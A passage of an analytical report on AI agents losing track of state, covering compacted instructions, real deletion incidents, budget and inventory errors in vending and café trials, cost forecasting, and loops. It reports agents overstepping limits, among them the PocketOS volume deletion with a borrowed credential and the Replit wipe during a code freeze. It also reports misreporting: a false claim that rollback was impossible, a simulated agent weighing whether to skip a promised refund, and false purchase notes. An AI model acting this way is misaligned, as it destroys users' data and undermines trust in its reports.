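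I think these results are compatible, because Chen's tests always ended with a request that the rule forbade, while half of the constraints that summaries dropped in the real sessions never became relevant again. Yue's task was closer to Chen's tests because the agent was already deciding which emails to delete. Once the instruction to wait was gone, deleting them was the natural next step.

### Storing constraints apart from the summary

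Wang and colleagues propose a fix that does not change the summariser. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last. It restates each one in a single sentence and adds it to a list, which the harness keeps outside the conversation and attaches to the end of every summary. The list is a simple form of the external ledger, a record that software keeps outside the model.

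The list retained 90.3% of constraints in chats, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. Multiple-choice compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The method takes little compute because the small model skips the tool output that makes up most of an agent's history. The slowest case took 13 seconds for 100,000 tokens.

Models complied with the constraint far better when given the list than when given the full, uncompacted history, so the list must do more than preserve the constraint. It also puts the constraint at the end of the input, right before the next request, where models follow instructions more reliably. A harness could put the constraint there without waiting for a compaction.

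Results may well be worse in ordinary use. The extractor keeps an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after the user changed the subject several turns later. By default, the constraints in these tests began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it clear that they would. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" applied to one particular job, so the extractor might well have left it out. The extractor was also weakest on constraints about what an agent may do, such as bans on sending or deleting things, retaining 88% of them compared with 97% of preferences such as metric units.

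As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor also adds instructions to its list but never removes them. If Yue had read the suggestions and told the agent to go ahead, the instruction to wait would still have been attached to the next summary, and the agent would have had two contradictory instructions.

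## Wrong beliefs about files and infrastructure

An agent can remember every instruction and still destroy the wrong thing because it is mistaken about the files or servers it is working on. Five losses between July 2025 and November 2026 seem to fit this pattern. The table applies to each the two-part test of whether the agent's record was wrong and whether a correct one would have prevented the harm. The verdicts are judgements based on published accounts.

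| Case | What the agent took to be true | What was true | State loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The destination folder existed | The command to create it had failed | Clear |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A delete command would remove only duplicates | It would remove the live platform | Clear |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleting a storage volume would affect only a test environment | The volume held the live database | Mixed |
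| Windows junctions, September 2026 | An old copy of a project contained only copies | 614 entries in it led elsewhere on the disk | Probable |
| William Baude's notes, November 2026 | Unknown | The deleted files were his current syllabus and a year of notes | Unproven |

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The `mkdir` command to create the folder failed, but the agent started moving files as though the command had worked.

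On Windows, the effect of a move command depends on whether the destination exists. If it is an existing folder, the file goes into it. If nothing has that name, the command renames the file instead. For example, if there is no folder called "archive", moving notes.txt to "archive" renames the file to "archive". Moving plan.txt to "archive" can then overwrite the notes. If every later move overwrites the previous file in the same way, only the last file is left.

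This fits the outcome in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, where the moves overwrote all but one of Gupta's files and attempts to recover them failed. The agent had little chance of noticing once the moves had begun, because renaming a file is a legitimate operation and the command can succeed every time while destroying the previous file. Listing the contents of the new folder before the first move would have exposed the problem.

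The agent's explanation was only half right. The agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location", according to a passage a reader quoted in the online discussion of Gupta's post, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. If the files overwrote one another, there was no such location, so searching for it could not have helped.

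This is the clearest of the five cases. Gupta had asked the agent to move the files, the agent needed access to them, and no instruction prohibited the move. If its record had shown that the folder was missing, the agent would have had an obvious reason to create it before moving anything.

### DataTalks.Club, command by command

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. By about 11 p.m., the agent had deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev describes each step in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026).

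Both sites depended on Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which is a list of the servers, databases and networks it manages. It does not search the cloud account for things missing from that list. Three commands matter here:

- `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and shows what Terraform would change.
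- `terraform apply` makes those changes.
- `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

| Step | Action | What the state file listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the new computer, the agent runs `plan` and then `apply`. Terraform starts building everything from scratch. | Nothing at first |
| 2 | Grigorev sees a long list of new resources, asks why, and cancels. Some duplicates already exist. | The duplicates |
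| 3 | The agent uses Amazon's command-line tool to tell the duplicates from the live platform and begins deleting the duplicates. | The duplicates |
| 4 | Grigorev copies the old Terraform folder across and points the agent to it, for comparison. The agent unpacks it, and the old state file replaces the new one. | The live course platform |
| 5 | The agent writes that it cannot finish the clean-up this way and runs `destroy`. | The live course platform, which Terraform deletes |

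At step 3, `terraform destroy` would have been a sensible command, because the state file listed the duplicates and the agent's task was to delete them. The agent ran it at step 5, after the state file had changed and the command no longer applied to the duplicates. It argued that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That would have been a good reason to use the command on the duplicates.

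Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains why the duplicates existed, but the danger to the live platform came from restoring the old state file, a correct and complete record of it, during a clean-up that depended on a different record. If the old file had stayed on the old computer, `destroy` could not have reached the platform.

The case passes both parts of the test. The agent gave its reason before running the command. Its task was to remove only the duplicates, and nothing in Grigorev's account suggests that it would have run `destroy` had it known the command would affect the platform. The mistake could have happened without compaction. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so that action was probably still in its history, but it did not work out how unpacking the archive had changed the state file.

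Grigorev made the same mistake. He had not noticed the agent unpacking the archive, found its argument logical, and let the command run. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, as he mentions in an interview with the software company Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Human approval adds little protection when the person shares the agent's wrong belief. In his timeline, Grigorev calls the command an "auto-approve" command, which means that Terraform did not ask for confirmation.

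He made some of the earlier decisions himself. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites in separate setups, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He describes the incident as his own fault.

The command removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the server cluster. Grigorev expected to restore the data from the nightly snapshots, but they had disappeared with the database. Around midnight he paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his console. They restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

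### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

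The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage on which a service keeps its data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a credential that would let it delete the volume and found one in an unrelated file, which PocketOS used for managing web domains. It then sent one `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted the system. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone, and its backups apparently were too.

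On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of them. Crane's team restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct bookings made since then from payment histories, calendars and emails. When Crane published his account of the incident, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

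Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and reports, as Tom's Hardware did, that the customer got all the data back. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggests, although the lost weekend was real.

The agent described its wrong belief when Crane asked for an explanation. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume. That is a plausible error for an agent working in staging. But this is another confession made after the fact, and neither Crane nor Railway has published what the agent wrote before sending the request.

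If the reply is accurate, the incident meets the first part of the test. It probably meets the second too, since destroying the live database would not have fixed a credential problem in staging. With correct information, the agent would at worst have destroyed some test data instead of the live database. It might still have deleted a volume without permission or used a credential intended for something else.

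Crane also says the agent broke rules, which the agent lists in its reply. The rule the agent quotes in full forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent may have broken the spirit of this rule rather than its wording. Crane says the project had its own safety rules too, but does not quote them. If one of them plainly forbade such deletions and was in the agent's input, the agent also disregarded an instruction.

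Permissions also contributed. Crane, like the agent, misunderstood the system, not knowing that a credential created for web domains could delete a live volume. Abdelwahab confirms that the credential gave access to the whole account and concedes that Railway's setup process did not make this obvious.

An experimenter could separate these causes by rebuilding the environment and rerunning the task with "production" displayed next to the volume in Railway's software, leaving the credential and the rules unchanged. If the agent then stopped, its wrong belief about the volume would be the main cause. If it still went ahead, better information would not have been enough to stop it.

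### Windows junctions and 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror (a second copy used for testing) of a project that analysed historical stock-option prices. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the developer's analysis of what followed. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old copy first.

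The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led into the live project. The script followed them and deleted what it found there, but left the junctions themselves in place.

According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, which the developer wanted to replace, and the other 48,218 were the developer's working files. The script ran for 103 seconds and had already finished when the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

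The deletion also damaged the folder where git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that all the reports go back to a single Reddit post, which has since disappeared. Antipov points out that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

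This is state loss if the agent believed that everything under the mirror folder was part of the mirror. The agent had been told to update the mirror and had permission to delete it. If it had understood correctly what the folder contained, it would have removed the links without following them. SC Media UK's account supports this reading, as it says the agent failed to recognise the junctions as links.

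The failure may have been a programming error rather than a wrong belief about the disk. The script deleted files but spared the junctions, so the agent may have known about the junctions and tried to write code that handled them safely. The script itself, or what the agent wrote while drafting it, would show whether the agent knew about them.

### William Baude's lecture notes

William Baude teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago. In November 2026, he asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude admitting that it had mistakenly deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, he recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

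Govorit Moskva's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that Baude published the chat, but press coverage focused on the apology. Claude told him it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness", which does not identify a command or a mistaken belief.

The agent could have given the same apology after several different failures. It might have written new versions of the notes, assumed they had saved correctly, and removed the originals, which would be the same kind of state loss as Gupta's. It might have mistaken the folder for a set of working copies. Or it might have known exactly what the files were and deleted them for some bad reason, in which case its record of the files was accurate. Changing page numbers doesn't require deleting anything, so the request alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

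### Replit and Amazon: two contested cases

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that offers online programming tools. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database of records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

Many people cite the case as an agent ignoring a direct order, and it may well be that. The agent also said it had taken the database to be empty because its queries came back empty, though the evidence for this is another of the agent's own confessions. If it did believe this, a correct record might have prevented the loss, because the command would no longer have looked harmless. But the freeze applied to an empty database too, so if that instruction was still in the agent's input, obeying it would have prevented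 the deletion whatever the agent believed.

A second error in the case is a better example of state loss. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. He tried, and it worked. A user who had trusted the agent would have given up data that was still recoverable.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes in December 2025. According to the report, the agent chose to delete and recreate an environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon publicly rejected this account of the cause and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of its two regions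 in mainland China.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. Overly broad access explains how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Whether this was state loss depends on what the agent believed the environment was, which would need to be known. If it thought it was replacing a disposable test setup, the case resembles PocketOS. If it knew that a live service depended on the environment and judged a short interruption acceptable, it used bad judgement despite knowing the facts. Amazon has an interest in blaming the permissions, but that doesn't make its explanation wrong, and narrower access would have prevented the outage in either case.

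### Four patterns behind the deletions

The same few errors recur across these cases, often two at a time.

**Success assumed without reading the result.** Gemini CLI issued a command to create a folder and assumed that the folder then existed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in the website task described earlier. Reading the command's output would help in many cases, but some commands print nothing when they fail, and Gupta's move commands could each succeed while doing the wrong thing. Checking the object the command was supposed to change is more reliable. For a new folder, this takes one short command, and the result goes into the agent's history, where the agent can use it to correct its next step.

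**Mistaking a shortcut for a folder name.** According to a November 2025 GitHub report, which the software company Docker retells in a blog post on such accidents, Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~`. To remove it, the agent ran `rm -rf ~`. The `rm -rf` command deletes a folder and everything in it, but on Linux and macOS an unquoted `~` is shorthand for the user's home folder. The command-line program made that substitution before running the command, which therefore targeted the home folder and all the user's personal files. With quotation marks around the `~`, the command would have removed only the stray folder.

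The junctions worked in much the same way, since each had the name of a folder inside the mirror but led to a folder outside it. `terraform destroy` is harder to guard against than a junction because it doesn't specify a target and acts on whatever the state file lists when it runs. Checking the state file first is reliable only if nothing changes before the command runs. An agent could have inspected the file at step 3, found only duplicates, and still destroyed the live platform at step 5.

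**Test confused with production.** People who work with both versions of a system often tell them apart by cues such as a coloured banner or a different web address. An agent that sends requests directly to a hosting service may see none of these cues. The PocketOS request identified the volume by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", which does not show whether the data is important. Abdelwahab similarly notes that an agent can misunderstand the difference between staging and production while the service handles both the same way. Sharing infrastructure makes the confusion more likely. Grigorev had put a new website and a live course platform in one Terraform setup, and Lemkin's agent was developing an application against the database that held the real records. Replit responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

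**Clean-up of objects the agent did not create.** Most tasks give an agent little reason to delete anything, so it has to make another bad decision before it deletes something it shouldn't, as at PocketOS. In a clean-up, the agent is already meant to delete things, so one mistake about which objects to remove is enough to cause a harmful deletion. Grigorev's agent was removing duplicates, and the developer's agent was clearing an old mirror. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error.

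Docker describes another clean-up, in which the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The outcome alone does not show whether the agent misidentified the folder or disregarded the limit he had set.

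One safeguard is to let an agent delete only what it can show it created during the task. Unlike a ban on all deletions, this rule lets agents remove their own duplicates and temporary files, which they often need to do. It would have protected the home folder, the family photos and the developer's live project, but the agent would also have needed the developer's permission to delete the old mirror. In Grigorev's case, the state file at step 3 contained the information needed to follow the rule. It listed the resources that Terraform had just created by mistake, until the agent replaced it with the old state file.

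## Miscounted totals and budgets

An agent can be wrong about quantities as well as files, and these errors often build up over many small steps. Staying within a budget takes three skills. In the folder example from the first section, the agent had to add up its own and its sub-agent's spending, know that 80 cents of its $5 was left, and forecast that another 130 pages would cost $2.60. An agent that is bad at one of these can overspend even if it is good at the other two.

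### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can keep a running total when the rest of the task is easy, with no planning required and all the necessary information in the input. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The total starts at zero. On each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the result.

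The researchers first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which had to answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

A model's chance of finishing a task without an error falls as the task gets longer, partly because small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% it is about 90%. The model has an even chance of an error-free run when n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

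| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets an agent manage tasks about ten times longer. On a test of single steps, the same improvement, from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, would look tiny, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

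The formula overestimated how long these models would last. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, Qwen3-32B would have lasted 69 turns, but its accuracy fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline came from the models getting worse at the task rather than from old mistakes carrying over.

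Either the growing input or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect, so length alone hardly affected them. Their accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. A wrong entry in an agent's history can therefore cause new errors in steps that don't depend on it.

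Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing earlier turns from the input reduced it, and having the models reason before each answer appeared to eliminate it. Qwen3 models that reasoned had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their input were all wrong or all correct. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

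Reasoning also let models handle far more additions at once. In another test, the researchers measured the longest list of words each model could total correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent, the gap between Gemini's result and GPT-5's corresponds to a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step, from about 99.8% to about 99.99%.

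All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors probably do better. The test also leaves out tools, and a real agent could add up its spending with a one-line program. But the program can only add the expenses it receives, and in the folder example it never received the sub-agent's spending.

### Knowing what is left

An agent's remaining money and stock also depend on events it did not cause, such as customer purchases, fees coming due and late deliveries. The agent therefore has to keep checking both, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

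*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark from Andon Labs, tests this with a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It orders stock from suppliers by email and directs a sub-agent that fills the machine, collects the cash and sets prices. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent has only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history in context, but it can save notes and check its money balance and stock at any time.

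Nine models each did five runs, and every model had runs that failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476.

These failures usually began with a delivery. When the agent placed an order, the supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent treated the goods as delivered and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine, although they sometimes arrived later in the day. The sub-agent reported an error because the goods were not there. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often settled on some other explanation and acted on it:

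- Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charge as theft and tried to report it to the FBI.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came. It then emailed the supplier every day about the missing delivery, and at one point demanded $30,926.50.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was "down to my last few dollars" when it still had about half of its starting money.

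These cases fit the definition of state loss well, since an agent that knew whether its goods had arrived would have had little reason to act this way. They also have little to do with arithmetic, because the agent could have looked up the correct stock or balance with one tool call.

Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. Across the nine models, the day sales stopped barely correlated (0.17) with the day the 30,000-token memory filled up. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more history did worse.

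The data support the narrower conclusion that a growing input does not by itself explain the failures. Once the 30,000-token input is full, each new message pushes out an old one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after that point. Much of its history was gone by then, so forgotten orders could have contributed. Forgotten orders are a poor explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures, because it stopped selling an average of 24 days before its input was full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have used notes to recover what it had lost, but it never reread the long summaries it wrote every day.

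### Newer simulations

Andon Labs has since released a harder version, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, on a chart that goes up to $10,000. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, but in a version where agents compete, so its score is not comparable with the others.

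Higher scores suggest that agents now keep a business going for longer, but they are a poor measure of record-keeping, because an agent with perfect records can still set bad prices. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both scored lower than the older Opus 4.7. Petersson links Opus 4.8's lower score to Anthropic's decision to drop some training in business skills, which is unrelated to losing track of orders.

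Other researchers have built similar tests, including RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket, and StoreBench and Merchant-Bench, which each simulate an online shop. *AutoVend* (2026) surveys these tests and objects that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Petersson describes a simulated run in which Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer that it would refund $3.50 and then did not send the money. In its reasoning, the model noted the unpaid refund and debated whether to skip it, since "every dollar counts". The agent's record was accurate, so this was dishonesty and not state loss, and better bookkeeping would not have helped. The logs are needed to make this distinction because, to the customer, the missing refund looks like a forgotten debt.

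### Shops with real money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent had a notes tool for balances and expected cash flow because its full history would not fit in the context window.

An AI agent that sold goods in an Anthropic trial lost money. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without finding out what they cost. It also announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, then offered them again within days. It may have forgotten the plan, but it gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for one, so it may have remembered the plan and given in. Anthropic lists memory among the trial's "substantial challenges" but does not distinguish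 forgetting from giving in.

In the next phase, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers, orders and deliveries, and its inventory system always showed what each item had cost. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The report on this phase, also called *Project Vend* (2025), shows that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes. But both the models and the tools changed during the trial, so nobody can say how much the better records contributed.

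Some figures were still wrong. A second agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, reported a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. The agent may have subtracted incorrectly, or it may have combined figures from two different counts, since $12,287.25 would be right for revenue of $2,712.75. A calculator would prevent only the subtraction error.

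Andon Labs went on to larger businesses, and in April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café. On some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the context window was the likely cause, because the agent "completely forgets" old orders once they drop out of it.

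Losing track of past orders could explain why an agent buys more of something it already has, but not why Mona bought canned tomatoes, which the café didn't use in any dish, or why Mona missed deadlines. Andon Labs could test this explanation by adding a list of past orders to the agent's input and seeing which of these mistakes stop.

By early June the café had lost almost $6,000 before fixed costs, according to Petersson's talk. Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5, and results improved modestly. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better manager, since Gemini ran the café during the unusual demand that followed the opening publicity.

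The company's San Francisco store, which ran on Claude models, had similar problems. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large, unnecessary orders in the store's first two weeks. Between March and late June 2026, the store took in $17,194 while its agent used $15,744 in tokens. An agent that tracked only stock and sales would miss that expense.

The number of things an agent has to track at once may matter more than how long it runs. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to an agent called Vendo. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods barely arrived in time. Yet Lukas Petersson, the co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the vending machine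 at Anthropic's office now runs so well that he doubts humans could do much better. He promotes agents that run businesses, so his praise deserves some caution, but he also volunteered that Vendo does worse when it gets many requests in parallel.

Vendo's false notes show the risk of relying on records that an agent writes for itself. If the agent records a purchase that never happened, reading the note later will only reinforce its mistake.

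### Forecasting what the rest will cost

An agent may keep an accurate record of how much of its budget it has used and still start a task that needs more than what remains. The agent has wrongly predicted what the task will need, which is not strictly a loss of state. From the outside, though, the result looks the same, because the budget runs out before the task is finished.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting separately from counting. They let each agent attempt a task with no budget, recorded the run, and then replayed it turn by turn. At each turn they told the model how much it had used so far and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model's answer was either a lower and an upper bound or a statement that it could not finish within the budget.

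The scoring rewards ranges that are both correct and narrow. Let R be the true remaining amount, and let the model predict a range from L to H. If R lies outside the range, the score is 0. Otherwise it is 1 − (H − L)/R, or 0 if that is negative. If 1,000 tokens remain, a forecast of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A forecast of 1,050 to 1,100 scores 0 because it excludes 1,000, and a forecast of 400 to 1,600 scores 0 because its width of 1,200 is greater than 1,000. Declaring a task impossible also scores 0 if the run succeeded.

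Five models made forecasts in four environments. In SWE-bench, the agent fixes real software bugs. In Search-R1, it answers questions that take several searches, and in Sokoban, it solves box-pushing puzzles. In Warehouse, it manages stock for 24 weeks within limits on money, time and storage space. The table shows how often the forecast range contained the true cost on successful runs.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
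|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Only one of the 20 combinations of model and environment exceeded 50%, and only slightly. In all 20, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and models that were worse at a task tended to be more optimistic about it. The paper appeared in June 2026 and does not cover models released since.

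Models that were better at a task were not much better at forecasting its cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and forecasting ability, but they describe forecasting ability in one place as the share of correct ranges and in another as the ability to predict whether a run will succeed. They also say the figure covers all 20 combinations, although Warehouse has no success rate. For the other 15, the paper's results give a correlation of about 0.44 between task success and the share of correct ranges. This falls to roughly zero without Qwen3-235B, which was poor at both. The two skills therefore seem largely separate, although the reported figure of 0.35 looks unreliable.

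The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of the budget. These predictions dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the forecasts were useful for deciding when to stop. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

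The savings were large despite the late warnings because a single "impossible" ends a run, even if the model would have changed its answer a turn later. Stopping a long run early also saves far more than stopping a short one. The savings were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero in Search-R1, where runs are short. In practice they would be somewhat smaller everywhere, because asking for a forecast at every turn also uses tokens.

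A harness can also make a forecast without asking the model. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues averaged the money or storage space used per turn so far and assumed that each remaining turn would use the same amount. This projection was often about as good as the models' forecasts for money, but the models usually did better for storage space, especially early in a run. This method requires the number of remaining turns, which is fixed in Warehouse but unknown when an agent is looking for a bug.

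Training improved some forecasts much more than others. Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right only 25.5% of the time about whether a Sokoban run would succeed, and training on examples raised this to about 90%. Predicting the resources a run would use was harder. The share of the model's predicted ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47% after training on examples and then by trial and error. Models trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on the other, so a developer would probably have to train a separate forecaster for each kind of task.

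## Loops and repeated actions

If an agent's input does not show that a step is finished, the agent repeats it because it still looks necessary. If the input still does not show completion after the second attempt, the agent can keep repeating the step until the money runs out or somebody stops it. Compaction, a misleading error message or a restored checkpoint can each hide that a step is finished.

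Some repeated actions, such as rereading a file or asking another agent the same question, only waste money. A repeated payment or email also changes something outside the agent, and one repeat is enough to do damage.

### A catalogue of 63 budget overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, lists 63 confirmed cases in which an agent ran up a bill its user had not intended. Khan searched the GitHub issues of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026. The other 47 entries include 28 in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 borderline cases.

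Khan sorted all 110 entries, not just the confirmed overruns, by their main mechanism. Three of the eight groups bear on repetition:

- **Retry loops** (27 entries, 12 frameworks). The agent repeats a failing call and pays for every attempt.
- **Growing context** (13 entries, 7 frameworks). Each model call sends a longer input than the last. In one entry, a component that monitored the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call.
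- **Delegation** (11 entries, 6 frameworks). Several sub-agents run at once and draw on the same budget. Each checks the balance before the others have recorded their spending, so all of them find enough money and together they overspend.

A typical harness resends the agent's whole history on every pass through a loop, so if each pass adds k tokens, n passes send k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. When each pass adds 2,000 tokens, 10 passes send 110,000 tokens and 100 passes send 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. Discounts for repeated text lower the bill, and compaction eventually shortens the history, but each step still tends to get more expensive as the loop continues.

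An agent can get stuck in a loop without losing track of state. If its history lists thirty failed attempts and it makes a thirty-first, it has an accurate record but is using it badly. The delegation cases fit the definition better because each sub-agent acts on a balance that is already out of date.

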